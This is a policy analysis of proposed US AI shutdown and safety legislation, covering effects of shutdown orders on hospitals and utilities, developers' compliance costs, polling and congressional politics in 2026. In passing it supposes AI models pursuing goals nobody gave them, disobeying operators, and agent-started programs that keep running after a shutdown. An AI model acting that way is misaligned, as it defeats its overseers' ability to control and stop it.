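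Orders under H.R. 9917 would be less insulting in this respect, because they would depend on what a model had done, not on its users' nationality. A full shutdown would affect a bank in Ohio and a bank in Lyon equally. Kerry, who wants Congress to replace "haphazard lurches" with a proper law, might see that as some progress. CyberScoop objects that no foreign government will want American agents if their developers must keep a remote switch ready. But any hosted model already has such a switch, including models hosted by European companies.

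Foreign customers worry mainly about who can order a shutdown, and why. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters that Europeans fear the United States could use their dependence on American models as an economic weapon. The bill would make that harder by requiring an incident first, but the Secretary would decide whether one had occurred, and foreign customers could not appeal. Publishing a summary of the evidence after each order would help reassure them. The Obama administration declassified many documents after the Snowden leaks for a similar reason, although distrust persisted.

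It is hard to say how much business American developers have lost. Kerry counts about 135 government-funded AI projects in 46 countries, but many governments wanted their own AI before June. Europeans also seem to have still wanted the American models. The Next Web's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (2026) reports that European finance ministers asked for guaranteed access to Anthropic's systems and that Austria suggested hosting the company in Europe. An American company would still be subject to American orders if it moved its servers there. A customer that wants complete protection from such orders has to run an open-weight model on its own machines, and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

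### Harm to hospitals, utilities and other dependent users

The Next Web also reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the danger of relying on a few models to the 2008 financial crisis. American institutions face the same danger.

Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to write up consultations and draft discharge letters. If a government order shuts down the model, doctors have to type their own notes, patients go home later and beds stay full. This is disruptive but manageable. The danger is much greater if the hospital also has an agent that checks laboratory results and alerts a doctor to urgent ones. When that agent stops, no alerts arrive, and staff may take the silence to mean every patient is fine.

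A shutdown order could stop an AI agent that adjusts a water utility's pumps after it has closed one valve but before it has opened another. A well-designed control system would return to a safe setting by itself, but the utility would have to build and test that protection before an emergency. An order might also come during a widespread cyberattack, when the utility's security staff need their AI tools most.

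The graduated steps in H.R. 9917 could spare users much of this harm, but each can leave some of the danger in place.

| Step | Likely effect on the hospital | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the model | Drafts and alerts arrive late | An agent may need only a few actions to do damage |
| Disable one capability, such as running code | Letter drafting continues | The model may cause harm in another way |
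| Suspend the accounts involved | None, unless the hospital's vendor shares a suspended account | The same behavior may appear in other accounts |
| Move users to an earlier version | Somewhat worse answers | Both versions may have the same flaw |
| Shut the model down | The tools stop working | Programs that agents have already started may keep running |

Suspending accounts is the best response when a criminal is misusing a model that otherwise works properly. It is much less useful when the model is pursuing a goal nobody gave it, because the same thing could happen in any account.

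The backup provision is weak in practice because CISA only has to consider a backup and the bill does not require spare computing capacity. If customers send a model a million requests a minute and the backup can handle 200,000, four-fifths will fail. The developer would need a priority list with hospitals and utilities near the top. On June 26, Commerce similarly restored Mythos 5 to infrastructure providers and cyber defenders before other customers.

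The text from the U.S. Congress also puts its protection for infrastructure in the wrong place. CISA must consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the general rule, but the Secretary does not have to when issuing an order. The order must be proportionate to the incident, but the Secretary need not weigh the harm the order itself would do. A grave incident could therefore justify a shutdown that hurt more people than it protected. Congress could fix this by requiring the Secretary to consider users who depend on the system before each order and to explain why a milder step would not be enough.

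The Secretary could not always exempt hospitals from a shutdown. If a model had started disobeying its operators, a hospital would be one of the worst places to leave it running. During a shutdown, hospitals would need staff who could still check laboratory results themselves.

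## How large the compliance costs are likely to be

Developers would pay to comply with a safety law every year, while users would bear the cost of a shutdown only if the government ordered one. Published estimates for testing, paperwork and reporting range from tens of thousands of dollars to a few million dollars a year per developer. The estimates mostly leave out delayed releases and extra computing, which could cost far more. The AI Kill Switch Act has no published cost estimate.

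### Estimates for frontier developers

The most detailed figures come from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, wrote while European negotiators were settling the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's proposal, the most demanding one under consideration, which called for risk testing with independent experts, technical documentation and a quality management system.

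For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it assumed a new team of five people working for three months at San Francisco salaries. Larger models would take longer to test. It based the other costs on interviews with experts, an earlier European Commission study, and what other regulated industries pay for similar checks.

| | Model at 10^24 operations | Model at 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | €362,500 | €644,042 |
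| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | About €824,000 | About €1.4 million |
| Share of the investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The second column uses the same computing threshold as California's SB 53, although the duties differ somewhat. A developer that released four models above that threshold a year would pay about €5.7 million, or less if it could reuse its documentation.

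The Future Society recommended stricter rules in the same memo, so it had a reason to find low costs. Some of its assumptions raise the total, such as allowing for a second outside evaluation after a failed first one. But the percentages look small partly because it counted the full price of the chips as investment in a single model. It put the investment in GPT-4 at €457 million and compliance at 0.22 percent of that, or about €1 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses an Epoch AI estimate of $41 million for GPT-4's training run alone. The same compliance work would cost between 2 and 3 percent of that.

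The euro totals are therefore a better guide than the percentages, but they leave out any delay to a release and the cost of meeting the proposal's cybersecurity and data requirements.

The Commerce Department arrived at a much lower figure for reporting alone. In September 2024 it proposed that companies that trained models using more than 10^26 operations, or owned very large computing clusters, report quarterly on their plans, security and safety test results. The department estimated that this would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, and thought that at most fifteen were above the thresholds. If there were fifteen, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly $42,000 at $125 an hour.

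That figure covers describing safety tests but not running them, and the department had a reason to make its own rule look easy to comply with. The estimate was never tested in practice because President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule in January 2025, before the rule took effect.

Other supporters of frontier rules argue that developers can afford the cost, without saying how large it is. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 1047's requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models whose computing cost more than $100 million. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) concedes that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, would cost developers more than lighter rules, but says that only a few well-resourced companies would have to pay. Both are probably right that the companies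 could pay, but that doesn't show that the rules' benefits would exceed their costs.

### What enforcement costs governments

Legislative analysts have produced firmer estimates of the cost to government. In August 2025 California's Assembly Appropriations Committee reported that SB 53 would cost the state's Department of Justice about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants. It did not estimate developers' costs, because its job is to review public spending. The committee also listed $2.5 million for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster, so the bill's total cost to the state includes spending unrelated to developers' safety duties.

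Legislators then amended the bill to send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The Senate's floor analysis of the final text repeated the earlier figures and included no cost for that office. The cost appeared only in the governor's proposed budget for 2026–27. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the budget included two posts and $618,000 for the emergency office, and eight posts and $2.2 million for the Department of Justice. California expected to need ten people to receive reports from every covered developer and enforce the act. Agencies have some reason to request more money than they need, so the real need may be smaller.

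A regulator that approves what companies do would need far more money. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot initiative for a state AI safety commission that could certify companies every year and delay increases in their models' capabilities. The office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, with companies paying most of it through yearly assessments that could reach 0.5 percent of their California revenue. It also warned that companies might change their research or investment plans, but did not estimate the cost of those changes.

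Federal estimates are even less informative about frontier developers' costs. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9466, AI Development Practices Act of 2024* (2024) estimated that the bill would cost the federal government $1 million over five years, but the bill was not a frontier safety law.

The budget office normally publishes an estimate after a full committee approves a bill, and no full committee has approved the Kill Switch Act. Even if one does, the estimate may not include a total for companies' compliance costs. The office has to say whether a bill's costs to private companies exceed a yearly limit, which was $200 million in 2024. If ten companies each spent $5 million, the total would be $50 million, and the office could simply report that the cost fell below the limit.

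### Why broader AI laws produce larger totals

Estimates for other kinds of AI law are easier to find, and people often quote them in debates about frontier safety. The best-known estimates cover the European Union's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats an earlier estimate that these rules would cost providers at most €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. It gives no such figure for developers of general-purpose models.

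The EU's code of practice for AI developers doesn't give a cost figure. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the code says only that handling the most serious risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". The article also cites an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that making one high-risk system compliant costs about $600,000, plus $100,000 a year after that.

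Broad laws have large total costs because they cover so many companies. The AI Act requires companies that use AI to make sure their staff understand it. The European Commission estimated that this would cost an average company up to €1,000 a year. That is a small amount for one company, but the duty applies to about 222,750 of them, so the total could reach nearly €223 million a year. The Commission was proposing to drop this duty, so a large estimated saving helped its case.

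One of its figures does bear on frontier laws. The Commission surveyed companies that had joined its voluntary AI Pact and concluded that high-risk rules would cost an average of 34 percent more if they took effect before common technical standards were ready. That average appears to count the 40 percent of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Without them, it would be about 57 percent. Either way, companies expect to pay more when nobody has settled what compliance means, and frontier developers looking for auditors face the same problem.

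StateScoop's *California’s high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions* reports that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions and bias, was projected to cost state and local agencies millions of dollars. A California Legislature analysis of SB 833, a bill on agencies' own use of AI, reported that the Office of Emergency Services expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year, more than seven times what it needed for SB 53. SB 833 would have required the office to supervise its own AI systems, while SB 53 only requires it to handle reports from a few developers.

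### A developer at the revenue threshold

SB 53 and the Kill Switch Act both set a threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue. For a developer that has just reached it, one percent of revenue is $5 million, enough to pay 20 people $250,000 each. That is a generous allowance for disclosure duties, since California wanted half as many people to enforce SB 53 against the whole industry. If specialists cost $500,000 each, the money would still pay for ten.

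The same $5 million is 5 percent of a $100 million training run, the smallest that the Kill Switch Act could cover. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. For a $1 billion run, $5 million is half a percent of the cost.

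The $5 million is smaller still relative to the revenue of the leading developers. Sam Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI would end that year with annualized revenue above $20 billion. At $20 billion, $5 million is 0.025 percent of revenue.

The cost of a delayed release, by contrast, grows with the developer's revenue. Suppose a new model raises a developer's revenue by 20 percent, and half of the extra revenue remains after the cost of running the model. Suppose also that a rule delays the release by one month and the next model still arrives on schedule, so the developer never recovers the lost month. The table shows the cost for two developers.

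| | $500 million in revenue | $10 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and paperwork for a year | $5 million | $5 million |
| One month's delay | $4.2 million | $83 million |
| Both, as a share of revenue | 1.8% | 0.9% |

For the smaller developer, delay costs nearly the same as staff and paperwork, and the two would be equal at $600 million in revenue. For the larger developer, delay costs almost 17 times as much as staff and paperwork. Delay would still be its larger cost, at about $21 million, if the new model raised revenue by only 5 percent instead of 20.

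Trade groups are therefore right to worry about delay, but mainly under approval laws such as the MONITOR Act. For the developer with $10 billion in revenue, even a 6 percent chance of a one-month delay has an expected cost of about $5 million, the same as its entire spending on compliance staff and paperwork.

Computing could be the other large cost. Monitoring like OpenAI's adds about 20 percent to the cost of the inference it covers. If a law required a developer that spends $1 billion a year on inference to monitor a quarter of it this way, the developer would pay an extra $50 million a year. Neither SB 53 nor the Kill Switch Act requires such monitoring, but a later law might, and it would cost far more than a reporting rule.

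Only a rough estimate is possible for the Kill Switch Act itself. A developer that hosts its own models might assign 20 engineers for six months to add the controls it still lacks, which would cost $2.5 million at $250,000 a year each. It might also want two trained people on duty at all times so that it could obey an order at any hour. That would take about ten people working 40-hour weeks, allowing for holidays and sickness, and would add $2.5 million a year at the same rate.

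The first year would then cost about $5 million, again 1 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold. The figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and it assumes CISA writes a modest rule. It also leaves out the harder work of tracking agents and their credentials, and what customers would spend on backup systems.

### How earlier predictions turned out

If regulators usually overestimate costs, even these modest figures may be too high. The main study of this question is *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999; journal version 2000), from the research institute Resources for the Future. It compared what agencies had predicted for 25 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, with later studies of the actual results. It counted a prediction as accurate if the actual cost was within 25 percent of it or inside the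 agency's range.

| What the agency predicted | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or other harm | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Agencies overestimated total cost six times as often as they underestimated it. But some of those rules cost less than predicted because companies didn't fully comply, or because there was less pollution to remove than the agency had thought, so the benefits were smaller too. Harrington and colleagues found no consistent bias in the two main federal agencies' estimates of cost per unit. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) estimates were too high for three rules, too low for four and accurate for four.

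New technology explains some of the overestimates. Before Congress limited sulfur dioxide from power plants in 1990, industry estimates of the cost ran as high as $1,500 a ton. By the late 1990s, companies could buy a permit to emit a ton for about $150. Smoke-cleaning equipment had worked better than expected, and plants had learned to burn more low-sulfur coal in old boilers.

Cost estimates can also be too high because of how agencies make them. Companies complain loudly about a figure that is too low, but few people have a reason to correct one that is too high. Agencies also sometimes weaken a rule after estimating its cost and don't update the estimate. But amendments can also add costs. California's budget shows that late changes to SB 53 gave the state's emergency office a cost that nobody had counted.

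Later reviews give the general finding weaker support. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 comparisons across nine case studies and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. They described the conclusions of earlier reviews as "largely suggestive" because the samples were small, often overlapped and sometimes measured only part of the cost. Few of the 28 studies had enough data to calculate a rule's total cost.

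Their most useful finding for AI is that companies complied with nearly 70 percent of the rules in a substantially different way from what the EPA had expected. A forecast for an AI law could go wrong in the same way. A developer might use its own models to draft reports and run tests, and so need fewer people than The Future Society assumed. Or it might respond to vague rules by withholding a model from one state, a cost that no estimate of staff time would include.

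The research applies only partly to AI. It gives some reason to doubt very high predictions of direct costs, especially from an industry that opposes a rule. We can learn little from it about delay, because Harrington and colleagues deliberately left out indirect costs such as discouraged investment and slower innovation. They cite economic models in which the long-run cost to society was 30 to 50 percent higher than companies' direct spending. Those models dealt with an economy of factories and power plants, so we shouldn't apply that percentage to AI. The research also doesn't show that agencies overestimate the cost of every rule. The government's cost forecast for automatic train control was at least roughly right.

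There is also less to correct for AI. The studies tested official forecasts that agencies had prepared for particular rules. The nearest equivalents for frontier AI are an advocacy group's memo and one figure for reporting hours, and these estimates are already low. It would be a mistake to reduce them further because regulators tend to overestimate costs.

### Evidence since SB 53 took effect

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and has not stopped developers from releasing models. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both came out in June, and the visible limits on them came from the federal government, not from California's reporting rules. This is only weak evidence that SB 53 costs little, because nobody knows whether either model would have come out a week earlier without it.

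Developers' spending is harder to observe. SB 53 makes them publish their safety plans and reports, but not what it cost to write them. Many would have done some of the work anyway, since 20 AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, according to CSIS. A company's total safety budget would greatly overstate the cost of the law, which is only what the company spends on work it would otherwise have skipped. One example is the summary of risks from internal use that large developers must send the state, normally every three months.

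Cost studies often use a poorly chosen baseline, meaning they misjudge what would have happened without the rule. Fraas and colleagues name this as one of the main reasons predictions turn out wrong. They recommend that agencies plan a follow-up study when they adopt a rule, because the necessary records are hard to reconstruct later.

New York and Illinois have a chance to do this before their laws take effect in January. Four kinds of record would answer most of the dispute:

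- hours and outside fees for each duty, with the same work in the year before the law for comparison;
- for each release, the date the model was technically ready, the date the legal work was finished and the date it came out;
- auditors' bills, starting with those for the audits that the White House has ordered;
- price increases and new reporting demands that developers pass on to their customers.

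Developers would have to supply most of the cost data, and they have an interest in the result. An outside auditor could check a sample of time sheets and invoices, and states could publish only combined figures to protect trade secrets. Data from companies that cross the $500 million threshold would be especially useful, because comparing their spending before and after could show how much the extra duties added.

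CISA would need similar records for the Kill Switch Act, and a list of the controls each developer already had. It could then use the time needed to add a missing control to check whether the rough figure of $5 million is close.

For large developers, the cost depends most on whether legal work delays releases. If legal work was never the last task finished before a release, the delay argument fails against disclosure laws such as SB 53. If legal work delayed even one release in twenty by a month, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would lose about $4 million per release on average, nearly as much as the $5 million allowed for a whole year's staff and paperwork.

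## Whether support in both parties leads to votes

A safety bill can fail even if it costs little. In polls, very large majorities support AI safety rules, and three state legislatures have enacted such rules, but by early December 2026 no federal frontier safety bill had become law. Possible reasons include compliance costs, the dispute over state laws, party leaders who don't want a vote, and members of Congress who think the narrow bills do too little.

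### What the polls measure

Support is highest when the question is most general. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 91 percent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. This is easy to agree with because a guardrail could mean anything from a published safety plan to a government license. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent supported the more specific idea of independent safety standards for AI companies.

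The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors stricter rules, also reports 86 percent support, but for a guaranteed shutdown capability. The group has a reason to ask questions that produce high numbers. But Quinnipiac, which has no bill to promote, found similar support for a different rule, so the sponsor probably doesn't explain most of the result. The Kill Switch Act would also let Homeland Security order a shutdown, and someone could support the capability without supporting that power.

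| Question | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The US should establish safety guardrails for AI | Quinnipiac | 91% |
| AI companies should have independent safety standards | Quinnipiac | 86% |
| Developers should have a guaranteed shutdown capability | AI Policy Institute | 86% |
| It is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control | AP-NORC | About 80% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 64% |
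| It is extremely or very important for the government to promote innovation | AP-NORC | About 50% |
| The same, for competing with China | AP-NORC | Slightly under 50% |

The AP-NORC figures, reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), suggest that the China argument is less persuasive to the public than to politicians. However, respondents rated each goal separately and could call both human control and competition very important, so the poll shows which goals people rate higher but not what they would give up.

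In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. Support therefore seems to remain fairly strong when a question mentions delay, though the survey came a year before the Hugging Face breach and also asked about data security. More recently, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

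People might answer differently if asked about higher prices instead of a delay. A pollster could tell half the respondents that a safety rule would raise the price of AI services by 1 percent, and tell the other half nothing about prices. The difference in support between the two groups would show how much the public cares about compliance costs. A second experiment could do the same with the claim that China would gain an advantage.

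The public may also want protection from a different danger than the one the shutdown bills mainly address. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said the poll found significant concern about AI threatening humans but much more worry about people using AI to hurt one another. The Kill Switch Act deals mostly with systems that misbehave on their own, and its sponsors talk much less about suspending customers who misuse AI.

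Republicans and Democrats both worry about AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders, but they disagree more about what the government should do, as the 24-point gap in the Annenberg poll showed. Few Americans think one party handles AI better than the other, and 67 percent disapprove of how President Trump has handled it. A member of Congress could see an opportunity in those numbers, because neither party has an advantage on the issue. But a member could also conclude that voters won't punish a party for doing nothing if they don't expect the other party to do better.

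### Votes in three state legislatures

The RAISE Act won Republican votes in both chambers of New York's legislature. In June 2025 the Senate passed it 58 to 1 and the Assembly passed it 119 to 22. Even if every Democrat voted yes, at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members did too.

None of the three state laws needed those votes, though. Democrats held large majorities in every chamber that passed one.

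| | Democratic seats in the Senate | Votes needed | Democratic seats in the lower house | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 30 of 40 | 21 | 60 of 80 | 41 |
| New York | 41 of 63 | 32 | 103 of 150 | 76 |
| Illinois | 40 of 59 | 30 | 78 of 118 | 60 |

All three governors, Newsom, Hochul and JB Pritzker, were Democrats too. Once they had agreed to sign, supporters did not need the larger majorities required to override a veto. In New York, the governor and the bill's sponsors did the hard bargaining after the legislature had voted.

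The New York result is still some evidence of Republican support, because Republicans voted for a stricter version of the bill than the one that will take effect in January. Its maximum penalties were ten times as high. But legislators risk very little by voting for a bill that is certain to pass. Republican votes for a safety bill would be better evidence if they decided the outcome, and no state has had such a vote.

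A vote in Congress would be that test. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Solender notes, and neither party has that many seats. A federal bill also needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A safety bill therefore can't pass Congress without Republican support, which the bills in California, New York and Illinois had but didn't need.

### Where the federal bills stand

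The main bills have at most two sponsors from each party, except the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which had three. The table shows where the bills stood in the first days of December 2026.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Agency in charge | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Homeland Security | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy | Sponsors asked leaders for a vote in September |
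| Senate negotiators' draft | Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R), Thune (R) | Commerce | Talks stalled in late September |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and two more from each party | Commerce | Sent to two House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D) | Commerce | Summary published on November 19 |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Commerce | New in the week of December 4 |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Commerce | Discussion draft |

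Of the three newest proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues call this "a start" and point out that one Republican is not enough to pass a bill. They also report that Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined her revised bill.

The House's Republican leadership decides which bills get a vote. In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until the House passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act before the election. He said AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". Later that month he appeared with Trump and several technology executives at the White House, and Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he promised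 "steady hands" but no legislation.

Johnson's refusal makes it hard to count supporters. While there is no vote, Republicans don't have to say whether they would vote for the Kill Switch Act or explain why they would oppose it.

The attempts in the Senate have been equally uninformative about how members would vote. Rand Paul stopped John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act in September by objecting to a request for unanimous consent, which fails if one senator objects. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate. Evidently, not all 100 senators will let an AI safety bill through yet, but the two objections don't show whether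 10 or 60 would vote against one.

### The September talks in the Senate

The best chance of a bipartisan bill in 2026 lasted about three weeks. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce one as early as the following week. Two of the three negotiators, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, controlled the steps the bill would have had to go through.

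Their draft was fairly demanding. It would have created a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposal to let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were meeting that duty. The government could also have blocked the release of some models it judged unsafe, and a company could have challenged that decision in federal court. In return, the bill would have overridden state AI laws.

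The negotiators wanted somewhat different things. According to Stan, Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The negotiators disagreed mainly over who would run the safety tests, and they were still discussing how much power the government should have.

Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive company. This casts doubt on the claim that compliance costs were the problem. OpenAI, a leading developer, would have had to meet the duty of care and might have had a release blocked, yet it was more willing to see a bill than many members of Congress were. It had long wanted one federal set of rules, so it may have been willing to accept these requirements in exchange for preemption.

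Opposition also came from the left. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations and made her doubts public on September 9. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) describes the dispute as mainly about how far the legislation should go. Cantwell opposed a light-touch approach and said she was against overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. She later published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

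Republican leaders weren't pushing hard either. On September 15, within days of AI researchers' public warnings about human extinction, Thune said the draft was the "right approach" but wondered whether it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect a vote and mentioned other priorities. Several senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their party's policy lunch that day, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

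By September 29 the talks had stalled. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. He said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. The delay frustrated him, although he had canceled a committee session on the bill before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

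The calendar was clearly one reason, but not the only one. Congress can pass a bill in days when its leaders agree, and they had not agreed on the central terms of this bill.

### Preemption

Preemption is the only issue on which sponsors visibly changed after the text did. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on the catastrophic-risk subjects it covered, and it had three Republican sponsors. Trahan's November revision would override only weaker state laws, and it has no formal Republican sponsor.

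The most obvious explanation is that Obernolte and the other two Republicans backed federal duties in exchange for preemption and had less reason to remain sponsors once Trahan removed it. This fits with Obernolte's earlier search for a Democrat who would accept that exchange. But an election took place between the two versions, and Trahan's party will control the House in January, so she needs Republican sponsors less than she did in July and can ask for more. Broadband Breakfast also notes that Trahan had published only a summary by late November, and a careful legislator might wait to read the bill before sponsoring it.

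Democrats have become less willing to give up state rules in exchange for federal ones. Lieu said in December 2025 that federal rules could displace state rules once Congress set a "reasonable standard". By November 2026 he would reject a bill that barred states from going beyond the federal standard, and he was drafting a testing and disclosure bill that set only a federal minimum. Hashim and colleagues find it remarkable that none of the three newest proposals overrides stronger state laws.

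Preemption by itself has almost no support. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it. The vote exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, senators saw no advantage in voting for a plan that would have blocked state rules and offered very little to replace them.

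The two sides still have to strike a bargain over preemption, where they want opposite things. A Republican may accept audits if the bill frees developers from state AI laws, while a Democrat from California or New York may accept a modest federal law only if it preserves their state's own law. A bill can satisfy both only if the federal duties are strong enough that few states would want to go further, and such duties cost more. The preemption dispute is therefore tied to the cost objection, because each concession to defenders of state laws makes a bill more expensive for developers, who would have to follow both federal and state rules.

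### Who should regulate, and who should test

The sponsors chose three different departments. The Kill Switch Act gives its powers to Homeland Security, Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy, and the rest chose Commerce. Trahan argues for Commerce because it would put responsibility "out in the open" instead of inside the national security agencies. Supporters of Homeland Security could answer that its cybersecurity agency already helps companies respond to break-ins.

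These choices also determine which committees examine a bill. A member of the Homeland Security Committee has some reason to prefer the Kill Switch Act, because that committee would then oversee the program, and a member of Energy and Commerce has the same reason to prefer FRONTIER. If each committee approved its own bill, the leadership would have to merge them, and the merged bill would have to specify which secretary could shut down a model.

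Members disagree just as much about who should do the testing. The revised FRONTIER Act and MONITOR rely on independent organizations, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Hawley, who favors government testing, told Roll Call that the administration already does some of it informally and that he wants "a little more process around it". Tillis wants the industry to design its own rules first, some of which Congress could then turn into law.

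Touchberry (2026) observes in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that Democrats generally want heavier regulation but that both parties disagree internally. Hawley would require more testing than Tillis would, and Cantwell wanted more from the Senate draft than Klobuchar did. Counting a bill's sponsors by party can therefore be misleading, because one Democrat and one Republican may represent two small groups that agree with each other but not with their own colleagues.

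### Members who think narrow laws are too weak

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has also called for a pause and compares AI with nuclear technology. On this view, a law that makes developers publish plans and maintain an off switch leaves the main danger in place and only requires companies to document it.

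A ban has less public support than the narrow rules, but more than its absence from most bills would suggest. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a survey in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, well below the 86 or 91 percent who support standards and guardrails. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism existed for a mandatory industry-wide pause. Congress could create one, but a US pause would not bind China, which is the objection Johnson and Trump make most often.

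Others accept regulation short of a ban and worry that a weak law would prevent a better one. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thinks the bill could arguably make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now, and that passing it could "slam" the policy window shut.

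This worry is reasonable where a bill includes preemption, because a weak federal law could remove stronger state ones and leave nothing in their place. It is less convincing for a bill that sets only a minimum standard. California's disclosure law didn't stop Illinois from requiring outside audits less than a year later, and may have made that step easier by getting developers used to the other duties. Trahan said her bill should "just be the start". But Congress rarely returns to a subject as quickly as a state legislature does, so a member who expects only one chance in several years has good reason to ask for more.

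The SAFE AI Act is an attempt to satisfy some of these members without a ban. It would let a federal AI center require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the center prohibit fully automated AI research, in which AI systems improve their successors without people. But most of the measures would not start for 18 months. The bill's duties are also too strong to count as narrow, even if it binds only a few companies, so it would probably lose some of the Republicans who like Moran's approach.

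There is no sign so far that supporters of a ban have blocked a narrow bill. Sanders and Trahan both spoke at an AI event in September where Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, also appeared. Members who want more than a narrow bill could still influence Democratic leaders in January, when the leaders will have to decide whether to bring up a bill that can attract Republicans or one that satisfies their own party.

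### Election spending

Both sides of the argument spent money on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants a national framework in place of separate state laws, collected $125 million in 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart lead Public First. Carson, a Democrat, also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Stewart is a Utah Republican. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026.

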